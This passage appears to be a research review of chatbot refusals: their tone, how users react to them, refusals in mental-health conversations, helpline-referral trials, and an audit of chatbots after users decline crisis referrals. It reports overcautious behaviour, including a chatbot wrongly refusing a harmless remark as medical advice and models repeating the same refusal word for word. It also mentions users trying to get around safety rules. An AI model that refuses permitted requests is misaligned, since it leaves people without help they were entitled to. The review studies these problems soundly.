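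An apology may not make the whole reply sound kind. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analyzed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to open with an apology and then escalate to moral judgments. A reader who remembers the judgment better than the apology might call the reply cold. Researchers who want to vary warmth therefore have to control the entire refusal, including the reason it gives.

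Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing tone itself in *Beyond Compliance*. They interviewed 22 creative writers while a chatbot refused ordinary requests, such as outlining a story. Each refusal gave two reasons and suggested three other activities, in one of five tones: standard, inspirational, criticizing, humorous or romantic. The standard version apologized briefly, the inspirational one began "I'm proud of your drive to deepen your craft," and the criticizing one included "I'm not here to spoon-feed your narrative laziness."

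The writers mostly agreed that a refusal should give both reasons and alternatives, although they disagreed about which reasons were convincing. They were divided about tone, largely according to the role they wanted the chatbot to play. Those who thought of it as a tool found encouragement unnecessary and preferred directness. Those who wanted a collaborator liked encouragement and felt it showed care. A few wanted a provocateur and took the criticism as a challenge. Some writers would not consider the content at all if the tone was wrong, while the others would accept a refusal in a tone they disliked.

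This suggests that no single level of warmth suits everyone, and it gives some support for letting users choose. But 22 interviews can't show how common each preference is, and GPT-4o wrote each version from scratch, so the reasons and suggestions changed somewhat along with the tone. The requests were also harmless, so the writers had good reason to be annoyed. Besides asking what the writers liked, Qin and colleagues asked whether a refusal made them willing to reflect on how they used AI, or whether they would rather ignore it or turn to another system. That is closer to uptake than liking is, but the writers were describing their reactions, and the researchers did not follow what they did afterward.

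### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied users' behavior instead of their ratings, using two large public collections of conversations with 15 models to estimate how refusals affected whether users sent another message. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation somewhat like an experiment in which chance decides who receives a refusal.

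Refusals reduced the share of users who continued the conversation by 3 to 17 percentage points for about half of the models with enough data, and had no clear effect for the others. A simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply. For one model, the apparent drop shrank from 21 points to 3 after Kireyev accounted for the content of the requests. Many of the models are old, and the data come from sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, so the exact figures may not apply to a current consumer chatbot.

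The method compares refusing with answering, so it does not separate the effect of refusing from the effect of the wording. For one version of GPT-4, however, Kireyev compared refusals by length and found that brief ones reduced continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. This fits with people's dislike of bare refusals, but requests were not randomly assigned to brief or long refusals, so differences between the requests may explain some of the gap.

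Continuing the conversation is also weak evidence that a refusal worked, because users often stay to pursue the same request. In one collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, 78% of the messages that users typed after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. About 17% used tactics to get around the model's safety rules, compared with about 5% of messages typed after the model had answered. Users who left may have given up, phoned a doctor or opened a different chatbot, and the records don't show which.

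Kireyev looked only at the message that followed the model's first reply, so few of these users had time to form an attachment to the chatbot. By contrast, *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) treats refusals in mental health conversations as experiences that extend beyond a single exchange.

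## Refusals in the middle of a supportive conversation

People who confide in a chatbot about grief or depression may have had weeks of sympathetic replies before it first refuses a request. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang and colleagues studied what such refusals are like for users. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, such as therapists and psychiatrists, all in the United States. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They defined a refusal as any reply that failed to engage with a request in the way the user expected, including a quiet change of subject.

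In the survey, participants read short accounts of refusals and rated their psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64, on either side of the neutral midpoint of 4. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance. Users also disagreed a lot with each other, and their ratings were spread almost as widely as if they had picked numbers at random. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effect (4.07) more favorably than the short-term one (3.49). A refusal may well hurt at first and help later, but participants were guessing how someone else would feel weeks afterward.

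### From expectation to aftermath

Tang and colleagues divide the experience of a refusal into five phases: the user's expectations, the message that triggers the refusal, the refusal's wording, the referral that often comes with it, and the aftermath.

Users form expectations of chatbots early. One man came to think of ChatGPT as a friend because he had read newspaper articles about people befriending chatbots and heard acquaintances describe wonderful conversations with it. When it refused to discuss something, he was angry: "You're my friend, you're supposed to talk to me about everything." Professionals thought such expectations were risky because nobody has settled what a chatbot's role is. One professional tells all her patients that she must act if she fears they will kill themselves. Both users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits in a similar way, before a user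 becomes deeply involved.

Many users felt misunderstood when the chatbot refused. One older man remarked that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He no longer felt that the chatbot was on his side, and he worried about what would happen to the information he had shared. A kinder tone would not have fixed a refusal like this, because the chatbot had misunderstood his remark. Users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. Professionals said they assess suicide risk by asking about plans, intent and means, and respond more strongly as the answers become more worrying.

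The central finding is that users distinguished hard refusals, such as "I can't talk about that," from soft ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. Hard refusals made some users feel ashamed, and one woman said they sounded "corporate." Soft refusals felt gentler at first, but another woman had learned to spot the stock phrases inside otherwise friendly paragraphs. She felt that they polluted the supportive voice, and she preferred hard refusals because she at least knew when she was being refused. Both kinds could feel like a loss of support, because an attentive voice had suddenly become impersonal.

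Her preference is a reason to be cautious about partial compliance, which participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues disliked least but saw only once. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has many chances to notice a hidden refusal, and may then wonder which other friendly paragraphs contain one.

Professionals generally supported referrals to human help, although one said that giving only a crisis number could seem like "the AI is hanging up on them." Users disagreed, partly because their access to care differed. The man who had been angry at ChatGPT lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, and later decided it had been right to send him for help. The older man already knew he could see a doctor and found it insulting to be told.

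Afterward, some users accepted the refusal and others tried another chatbot. Therapists also anger clients when they have to report a suicide risk, but they can often repair the relationship in later sessions. According to Tang and colleagues, current designs give chatbots little guidance on what to do when a user pushes back.

### Does earlier warmth make a refusal hurt more?

These accounts suggest that a refusal hurts more when it follows warmth. A failed search leaves the user without an answer, but someone whose chatbot has comforted them for weeks and suddenly replies in stock phrases may feel they have lost the comfort as well. The change in tone may then matter more than the wording, since the same sentence could seem ordinary from a curt chatbot and painful from an affectionate one. This is a form of expectancy violation, as in the experiments with angry customers, except that the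 expectations come from weeks of conversation rather than from a name and a portrait. Tang and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should therefore judge a refusal together with the tone and disclosures that came before it.

The argument is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support, and the study didn't compare a warm chatbot with a neutral one. The accounts in the survey came from 11 news articles and 7 social media posts. Most of the accounts were negative, because people seldom post about a refusal that suited them. They are useful for learning how refusals go wrong, but not how often.

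The users' distress may also have other causes. A lonely or depressed person might take any refusal badly, and one professional expected a hopeless user to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me." Another man knew that the chatbot was "just the machine with safety protocols" and still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help him in an online conflict. He may have been reacting more to not getting the help he wanted than to a change of voice.

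Wording also mattered to some users. One woman liked a refusal from the companion app Replika, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic," because the wording put the refusal down to the system's limits instead of blaming her. Developers could avoid blaming users without giving this excuse, which would be false if the company had ruled the topic out.

Interviews with people who have closer attachments give some support to the contrast argument. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen had experienced conflicts with their companions, some caused by safety restrictions and others by memory failures or system updates. One man told his usually affirming companion that a classmate had bullied him, and it replied, "I'm not interested in talking about that." He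 compared the exchange to talking to a wall. Updates and lost memories hurt too, so a break in continuity can apparently be painful even without a refusal.

Seven of the 16 participants broke up with their companions, for various reasons, and five of them later returned. A painful break therefore doesn't always end contact, and there may be another chance to warn the user. But the participants volunteered to discuss unusually close relationships, and several returned because they were lonely, so they may not be typical of chatbot users.

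### Repeating the same refusal

In a long conversation, a user may ask for the same thing again and get the same refusal word for word. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this refusal looping. In one of its examples, a user argues that a store has insurance, and the chatbot answers, "I cannot encourage illegal behavior." The user objects that nobody is getting hurt and gets the same sentence again.

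The researchers created simulated users for 298 situations, most of them morally questionable, and had each talk to five models. They ran every conversation twice, once with instructions that made the simulated user gradually angrier and then more detached. Another model labeled the failures in the resulting 2,980 conversations. Human reviewers considered 92 of 100 sampled labels appropriate.

| Model | Conversations with looping, no planned escalation | With planned escalation |
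|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 10% |
| Cosmo-3B, trained for prosocial replies | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46% | 45% |
| Emotional Llama 8B, trained for empathy | 62% | 54% |

Emotional Llama, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training on empathetic and supportive material, looped about twice as often as the original. It may simply be a worse model, so this doesn't show that training for empathy causes looping. Its replies were more repetitive in general, and one of the two AI judges rated them barely more empathetic than the original's (6.14 against 6.12 out of 10). All five models are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

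Deng and colleagues argue that repeated refusals lead users to escalate or give up. Their experiment can't test this, because the simulated users followed a script that set when they became angry and when they withdrew. An experiment by Nahar and colleagues offers a little evidence from real people. Giving reasons for a refusal no longer clearly helped once refusals became more frequent, but these refusals didn't follow a supportive conversation.

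The proposed remedy is to repair the conversation instead of ending it. The chatbot would still refuse, but it would respond to what the user has just said and suggest a next step. If the user who wants to stop an antidepressant asks for the schedule again because "it's only a low dose," the chatbot could still withhold the schedule but explain why even a low dose can matter.

Setting a limit while staying supportive is hard because sympathy can weaken the limit. One failed reply begins, "I understand, it may not feel like much," which partly accepts the user's excuse. In 68% of GPT-4o's conversations with escalating users, the model was labeled as either letting sympathy blur its moral point or insisting on the rule while ignoring what the user had disclosed.

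### Compassionate completion

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, offer the most detailed plan for staying warm during a refusal. They use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress a user feels when a safety rule suddenly cuts off an emotional conversation. In place of the abrupt refusal, they propose a "compassionate completion standard," a series of steps that borrows from counseling. The main steps are:

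| Step | What the chatbot does | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Before any crisis | States its limits | "I'm an AI with safety rules to keep us safe." |
| When risk appears | Acknowledges the feeling | "It makes sense that you'd feel overwhelmed after all you've been through." |
| Next | Explains that a rule applies | "Some of my safety rules might limit this topic." |
| Then | Offers two to four safe options | A calming exercise, a message to someone trusted, or a planned helpline call |
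| At the limit | Takes responsibility for it | "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." |
| Handover | Helps prepare the next step | "Let's plan what you'll say when you reach out." |
| At the end | Leaves the conversation open | "When you come back, we can keep building on what's working for you." |

The plan addresses several complaints from the interviews. The AI warns users of its limits, admits that a rule applies and avoids blaming them. This is also more open than the soft refusals that one woman had learned to distrust. Helping users prepare for a call could make them more likely to make it, because deciding what to say beforehand removes one obstacle.

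But Ni and Yang have no outcome data. They illustrate the harm with one anonymized user post, and they call the standard a design hypothesis that needs randomized trials, including tests of whether the compassionate steps prolong dangerous conversations. That concern is serious because someone in immediate danger may not have time for several rounds of acknowledgment. Users might also do the calming exercise instead of calling the helpline, since it is easier and keeps them with a familiar chatbot. Developers could partly avoid this problem by putting emergency help first when the danger is immediate. One of the two researchers founded an organization that works on AI in education and mental health, which is another reason to want independent trials.

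### When the warm model goes away

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the older model as an option within days. The episode shows how attached users may respond when a company replaces a model they find warm, though it didn't involve a refusal.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Some users wrote as if someone had died. One wished for "a chance to say goodbye," and another said a companion called Rui could not exist on the new model: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For one user, greater ability did not make up for a colder manner,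 because "a lot of smart people are assholes."

Users also objected to having no choice. Among posts with coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed," 51.6% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of other posts. Language about grief and companionship showed no such pattern. Lai sees this as consistent with psychological reactance. However, only 31 posts used coercive words, and people who write that a company forced something on them are likely to mention choice too, so the link may partly reflect vocabulary.

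The percentages describe only people who posted under a protest hashtag, so they don't show how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o. Some posters may also have exaggerated their grief for an audience. Still, the protest suggests that a developer can't treat lower warmth as a minor adjustment once people rely on a persona. Few posts described moving to another service, perhaps because users believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o. Attached users may therefore stay and protest a change that others would avoid by switching chatbots.

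### Keeping the warmth or starting with less

Staying warm while refusing would remove the contrast and might make the accompanying advice more effective. One professional whom Tang and colleagues interviewed suggested that a chatbot could give a user a list of people to call and later ask whom they had called. People dislike disappointing someone they feel close to, so a user who is attached to the chatbot might be more likely to make the calls. Nobody has tested this, and a user might also falsely claim to have called someone to avoid disappointing the chatbot.

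A chatbot that starts out cooler has less warmth to lose when it refuses, but people may tell it less. The older man who felt insulted by the referral had found it easier to be honest with a chatbot because he didn't fear its judgment. A user who finds the chatbot cold might never mention the plan to stop an antidepressant, so the chatbot couldn't warn them about it. Some users would probably choose a warmer competitor.

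Developers have good reason to begin by having the chatbot state its limits early, because this is compatible with either approach and would be useful even if the contrast argument is wrong. Lowering expectations worked with angry customers, but that was within a single short chat. Users may have forgotten a notice from the first conversation six weeks later, so the chatbot would need to repeat it when the subject turns to medicines or self-harm.

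The right amount of warmth is harder to determine without an experiment that separately varies the warmth of the conversation and the warmth of the refusal. Until then, a cautious developer could make a persona only as warm as it can remain while refusing. If a separate safety system writes refusals in a flat voice, they will almost certainly contrast sharply with a very affectionate persona. The developer could have the main persona deliver the refusal just as firmly, or make that persona less affectionate from the start. Making it less affectionate later would cause attached users the kind of loss that the #Keep4o protesters described.

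## Messages that bring people in crisis to a helpline

A chatbot that declines to discuss suicide usually offers a helpline number instead, which helps only people who use it. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt et al., 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month take an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch national helpline's website. About 70% of them score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Calling would probably help many of them. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, covers nine studies of telephone helplines, all of which found that suicidal distress fell after calls. However, people tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better without calling.

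Several research teams have tested ways to get more people in crisis to contact a service. Most used short scripted messages or human counselors rather than a chatbot with a warm persona. But they counted how many people used a service or said they had. Few studies of chatbot tone have done this.

### The Koko trial

Koko is an app where people post short descriptions of stressful situations and other users suggest less upsetting ways to see them. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied 39,450 people who signed up in August and September 2017. The app randomly assigned each person to one of two versions, which differed only in what happened after a crisis.

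Software classified every post by whether someone was at risk of serious, imminent physical harm from themselves or an abuser. Three trained moderators reviewed each post unless the software's confidence was above 95%. When tested on more than 10,000 posts that people had labeled, the software found 64% of the crisis posts, and 90% of the posts it flagged were real crises. The system flagged posts from 1,580 users.

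A scripted bot called KokoBot then messaged these users, asked what was troubling them, and showed them a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. Users in the control group saw the list and went back to the app. The 775 users in the treatment group went through further steps:

1. The bot asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?"
2. Those who answered "very likely" went back to the app, so that nothing would delay them.
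3. The others saw a menu of five common reasons for not using the services.
4. When they tapped a reason, they read a short reply to it.

Just over half of the reluctant users chose "I just want to chat," and 43% didn't want anyone to call the police. Reasons also included having thoughts that were too intense (31%), not trusting professionals (20%) and having no phone (14%). Someone afraid of the police would read in reply that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. The replies were also sympathetic, mentioning other users who had felt the same way and acknowledging that each concern had some merit.

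The researchers deliberately left out one of the most common reasons, the belief that one isn't in real danger and can cope alone. They couldn't know whether a particular user was wrong, and telling someone so might have felt dismissive. The message therefore mainly addressed worries that a few facts could ease.

Five hours later, the bot invited everyone to a follow-up survey, and 652 people (41.3%) answered. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group said they had tried one of the services, compared with 39.8% of the control group (p = 0.02). This is a relative increase of 23% (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%). If nobody who ignored the survey used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one additional person using a service for every 23 in the treatment group.

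The effect on reluctant users may have been larger than the average effect. In the treatment group, 69.0% of those who had answered "very likely" later reported using a service, compared with 43.3% of the rest. If the control group had the same share of willing people, about 22%, and they used the services just as often without being asked the question, then about 32% of its reluctant members used one. The message would then have added roughly 11 or 12 percentage points among the people it was written for. But the question alone may have prompted some willing people to act, which would make this estimate too high.

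The self-reports may be unreliable. The survey asked, "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?", and someone who had only opened a helpline's web page could have answered yes. For about four in ten of those who said yes, the researchers don't know which service they used. Of the people who had told the bot it had flagged them by mistake, 41% later reported using a service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people really were in crisis and had been reluctant to admit it. That is plausible, but others may have answered loosely. Loose answers in both groups wouldn't by themselves create a difference, but people whom the bot had urged to use the services might have felt more pressure to say they had. One of the researchers co-founded Koko.

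About three-quarters of survey respondents rated their experience with the bot as good, and the two groups did not differ significantly. A developer looking only at these ratings would have concluded that the extra steps made no difference.

### The Dutch helpline trial

Van der Burgt and colleagues adapted the idea for the Dutch self-test in late 2022. They recruited people with severe suicidal thoughts who did not say they were very likely to contact the helpline. Participants then said why they might not want to talk to a counselor. The most common answer was that their problems weren't serious enough. Others doubted that the helpline could help, were scared to talk about their feelings, or preferred to solve the problem themselves.

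The researchers randomly assigned 610 people to a message tailored to their answer and 612 to the website's usual general advice. The tailored message had a friendly, informal tone. It quoted someone who had sought help and two counselors, and mentioned that the helpline receives about 450 requests a day. At the end, everyone could choose between buttons marked "exit" and "helpline."

| Among the 772 people who finished | Tailored message | General advice |
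|---|---|---|
| Clicked through to the helpline | 33.1% | 35.7% |
| Likelihood of contacting it, before (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| Likelihood of contacting it, after (1 to 5) | 2.78 | 2.55 |
| Satisfaction with the self-test | 8.55 | 8.21 |

The tailored message did not increase clicks. The upper end of the confidence interval is a benefit of about four percentage points, less than half the difference in the Koko trial. However, people who read the tailored message said they were more likely to contact the helpline, and they were slightly more satisfied with the self-test. Both differences were statistically significant.

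One explanation for the mismatch is that the button meant talking to someone right away, while the rating could refer to any later time. Someone alone with the phone at midnight might call the next day, but the helpline is anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check. Another is that people often intend to do things they never do. Some may have given a higher rating because a kind message had just encouraged them to, and raising a rating takes no effort. If the researchers had measured only intentions, as most studies of chatbot tone do, they would have reported a success.

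Several differences between the two trials could explain why only Koko's found an effect. Both groups in the Dutch trial said what was holding them back, so the researchers tested only the reply, whereas Koko's control group wasn't asked anything about using the services. The Dutch message also had to address beliefs that Koko had left out of its message, such as "I would rather solve it myself," which are harder to change with a fact. The Dutch trial measured clicks, which is stricter than asking people whether they had tried something, as Koko's trial did, although a click doesn't show that the person spoke to anyone.

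### When people have already tried a helpline

*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith et al., 2024) used a version of the Koko message repeatedly with the same people. The 74 participants, US adults with recent suicidal thoughts, received six short phone surveys a day for two weeks. When someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, the software offered crisis services, asked what was keeping them from using those services, and responded to the answer.

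The software sent this message 221 times to 36 people, who opened and submitted it 87% of the time. Nobody reported using a crisis service afterward, although participants rated the tool's usability at 75.6 out of 100. The main reason was that they didn't think a crisis service would help. Some were speaking from experience, since a third of participants had called a crisis line before and rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. A short message can correct a false belief about the police, but it does little for someone who called and found the conversation useless.

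The study had no control group, and the low threshold meant that many messages reached people who were not in immediate danger. The follow-up survey came after only an hour, although the researchers also asked about crisis services once a day. The result suggests that repeating the Koko message to people with long-standing suicidal thoughts may achieve little, though it doesn't show that the message is useless. A chatbot that someone confides in every night would have the same problem with repetition.

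### Short courses, counselors and cards

Some researchers have offered people more than a short reply. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, ran a randomized test of a short intervention embedded in social media, where many platforms automatically show hotline numbers to young people who post about suicide. Dobias, Morris and Schleider (2022), in *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*, studied three Koko mini-courses of five to eight minutes each and measured hopelessness, self-hate and the desire to stop self-harm. A course like this might calm someone enough to call a helpline, but it might also replace the call, as might the calming exercise in Ni and Yang's plan, so researchers need to measure relief and contact with a service separately.

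The largest test of a supportive conversation used human counselors. *Electronic Bridge to Mental Health for College Students* (King, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2022) screened about 40,000 students at four US universities and randomly assigned 3,363 who were at risk of suicide and not in treatment. Half could exchange online messages with a counselor trained in motivational interviewing. The counselors were affirming, left decisions to the student, and wrote up to twice to students who didn't respond. The control group saw feedback on their screening results but was not offered counseling. Everyone saw contact details for local services.

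Six months later, 31.1% of the students offered access to a counselor and 31.9% of the control group had received therapy or medication. The offer made no detectable difference, probably in part because only 21% of those students ever wrote to the counselor. Even if the conversations had raised the share getting care by 10 percentage points among those who wrote, the overall rise would have been about two points, which the trial could easily have missed.

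Students who sent the counselor at least two messages did have 57% higher odds of treatment than the control group. But the students who chose to write were more depressed and readier to seek help at the start than those who didn't, so they might have found care without the counselor.

The trial also shows a drawback of giving people a choice. In keeping with motivational interviewing, students in the counseling group could choose whether to view their feedback, and 28% never opened it. The control group saw theirs automatically. Optional feedback may feel more respectful, but some students at risk missed information they might have used. A chatbot that asks "Would you like me to share a helpline?" could similarly leave some users without the number. It could instead give the number first and then make clear that calling is the user's decision.

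At one university, several students asked whether the counselor was a bot. Kind, carefully worded messages from a stranger can apparently seem automated even when a person writes them.

*Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) studied a simpler expression of warmth. Veterans who had contacted a crisis line received nine greeting cards with caring messages over a year, each with a list of places to get help. Either a clinician or a fellow veteran, chosen at random, signed the cards. Among 94,310 veterans, 68.5% of those who got cards from a clinician and 69.0% of those who got cards from a fellow veteran had an outpatient mental health visit within a year. The figures came from medical records rather than self-reports.

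It is less clear whether the cards themselves helped, because the researchers compared recipients with veterans who had mostly called before the program began, and the pandemic changed how people used health care during this period. After adjustment for differences between the groups, recipients started outpatient mental health care at a 19% higher rate. Before adjustment, a smaller share of recipients had a visit (70.9% against 75.1%), so the apparent benefit depends on the adjustment. Suicide attempts were about equally common in both groups.

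### What the active ingredient could be

A barrier reduction message does at least three things. It asks about the obstacle ("What puts you off calling?"), gives information ("Helplines very rarely send the police") and shows empathy ("A lot of people worry about that"). The randomized comparisons only partly separate these parts.

| Trial | What one group received and the other did not | Outcome | With it | Without it |
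|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koko | A question about using the services, then sympathetic replies to objections | Said they had tried a service | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Dutch helpline | A friendly reply tailored to the person's reason | Clicked through to the helpline | 33.1% | 35.7% |
| Students | An offer of online counseling | Received care within six months | 31.1% | 31.9% |
| Veterans | A fellow veteran's signature instead of a clinician's | Had an outpatient mental health visit within a year | 69.0% | 68.5% |

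Asking people about using a helpline may account for much of the effect. Such a question makes a person consider a specific action instead of scrolling past a phone number, and current chatbots seldom ask one. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their question about likelihood could have increased use by itself. The Dutch result fits this idea because the tailored reply added nothing once both groups had named their obstacle. About a third of each group also clicked through, compared with the usual rate of under 10%. That comparison is loose, however, because the trial participants were volunteers and had to choose between two buttons at the end.

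The case that information makes these messages effective is weaker. In the Koko trial, neither which reasons people explored nor how many predicted whether they used a service. If specific facts made the difference, some replies would probably have helped more than others, although the groups were too small to rule out such a difference. Information may still help the minority who are held back by a factual mistake, such as believing that every call brings the police.

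*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) also found no benefit from tailoring. In Australia, the researchers sent people who clicked on a search advertisement either to a general support page or to one designed for their age group. About 25% of visitors to the general page engaged with it, compared with 21% for the tailored pages. Staying for two minutes was enough to count as engagement, so this is a weak measure of seeking help. In an earlier US campaign by the same team, 664 clicks on a plain advertisement for the national hotline led to 101 calls. There was no comparison group, and many of these people may already have been looking for a number, in which case a working link may matter more than the wording around it.

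The effect of empathy is the hardest to assess because the Koko replies combined it with information, and the Dutch message combined it with tailoring and quotations. The Dutch result is more discouraging because the friendlier, more relevant message improved satisfaction and intentions but did not increase clicks. However, the general advice it was compared with came from a suicide prevention service and was probably not cold, so the difference in warmth may have been small. Empathy could also make someone willing to mention suicidal thoughts in the first place. None of these trials measured that, because a questionnaire or a public post had already revealed the risk.

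Newer projects are more conversational. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, used instructions based on established crisis methods to turn a GPT-4 model into a self-help chatbot for people with suicidal thoughts. Bornheimer, Lapidos and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing an Intervention to Increase Engagement with the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Resource*, adapted a single session that encourages people with schizophrenia and related disorders to use the US crisis line. Screenwise, a website for parents, describes a planned French trial that will compare having a professional contact young people on social media with giving them resources alone. The trial will show whether human contact adds something, but it can't isolate the effect of warmth because a professional also brings skill and judgment.

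To isolate the effect of tone, researchers could give everyone the same helpline number and separately vary the question, the information and the sympathetic wording. If sympathetic wording raised helpline use from 40% to 43%, they would need about 4,200 people in each group to answer the follow-up survey to detect the difference reliably. At Koko's rates of flagged posts and survey responses, that would require about half a million new users. Few mental health apps could run a trial this large, but a large chatbot company could. It could also record taps on the helpline link instead of relying on a survey. Everyone in the trial would receive at least a standard referral.

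## What chatbots do when a user in crisis declines a referral

Researchers who test crisis messages usually write them in advance. A language model writes each reply during the conversation, so it also has to respond when the user declines a referral. It could repeat the referral, ask what the problem is, or drop the subject. Until late 2026, safety tests mostly checked whether a chatbot offered a referral and rarely checked what happened next.

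### A script with ten refusals

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran one script with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each chatbot had 150 conversations, for a total of 2,550, and every conversation had three phases:

1. A simulated user disclosed a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act.
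2. Once the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user declined again each time the chatbot repeated the recommendation, up to ten times. The phase ended early if a reply contained no referral.
3. The user asked to talk about something else and chatted about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied.

The main measure, persistence, was the number of user refusals after which the chatbot still recommended help. The researchers defined referrals broadly, counting even a passing mention of a crisis line or advice to stay near another person.

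The chatbots gave a referral in every conversation, 99.7% of the time in the first reply. Nearly all of these first referrals named a specific service, and about 73% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. The chatbots differed greatly after the user declined. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through 9.94 refusals, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, but 27% of all conversations still included a referral after the tenth refusal.

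A chatbot could stop mentioning outside help as soon as a user declined it. Claude Opus 5 first gave one user crisis line numbers for two countries. When the user preferred to keep talking, its next reply included "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The chatbot still checked on the user's safety but no longer mentioned outside help.

The table compares five of the chatbots. The first four columns show the percentage of replies after a refusal, and the last shows the percentage of conversations.

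| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers to help | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the topic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5 | 97.0 | 1.6 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5 | 79.9 | 12.2 | 96.7 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2 | 83.5 | 1.6 | 97.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.0 |

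Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent chatbot in recommending help, and it worded every reply differently, but it rarely asked whether the user was safe. A person who has just said they intend to act, and who has refused a helpline nine times, probably needs somebody to find out how immediate the danger is. GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always asked about safety, and it also kept recommending help through about eight refusals on average.

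A low persistence score is also hard to interpret, because the measure counts only an unbroken run of referrals. A counselor who responded to "no thanks" by asking what had happened that day, then brought up the helpline again two minutes later, would score zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost zero but returned to the referral in 76% of conversations after the user changed the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in only 1.3%, which looks much more like giving up. The script switched the subject to medieval history as soon as a reply lacked a referral, so the audit can't show what either chatbot would have done if the user had kept talking about suicide.

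The chatbots were somewhat more persistent when the disclosure was more serious. They kept recommending help through an average of 4.27 refusals when the user intended to act, compared with 3.01 when the user had a passive wish to be dead. The difference was clearer after the topic changed, when they returned to the referral in 68% of conversations where the user intended to act and 40% of those where the wish was passive. Persistence still depended far more on which chatbot the user was talking to than on how serious the disclosure was.

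### Newer versions and missing questions

Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in every pair the newer version was less persistent in recommending help. Most of the evidence for a substantial decline comes from OpenAI's two pairs, in which persistence fell by about half. GPT-5.6 Luna was still recommending help after the tenth refusal in 66% of conversations, compared with 21% for its successor, GPT-6 Luna. In both Claude pairs, the older version's persistence was already close to zero, so it had little room to fall. Gemini Flash's persistence fell from 9.94 to 9.33, partly because the newer version sometimes returned a blank reply, which the study counted as dropping the referral.

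The audit doesn't explain why OpenAI's newer models did worse. OpenAI may have trained them to respect a user's stated wishes, or the change may be a side effect of something unrelated. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model that passes a test of first replies will respond as well as its predecessor did when a user declines a referral.

Every chatbot seldom asked why the user didn't want help. Only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2.0%) asked about barriers. About half of the 8,818 came from the three most persistent chatbots, so the figure partly reflects their behavior. But even GLM 5.3, which asked most often, did so in only about one in eight of its replies after a refusal. The count excludes replies that guessed at an obstacle and addressed it, for example by mentioning that a service is free and confidential.

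In the Koko trial, asking reluctant users for their reasons and responding to those reasons increased reported use of crisis services, so these chatbots omit one of the few steps supported by some evidence. Several of the scripted refusals included a reason, such as "Talking to someone else isn't going to fix this," which a chatbot could have addressed without asking a separate question. The audit can't show whether this would have worked, because the simulated user declined whatever the chatbot wrote. It measures only whether a chatbot delivers a referral.

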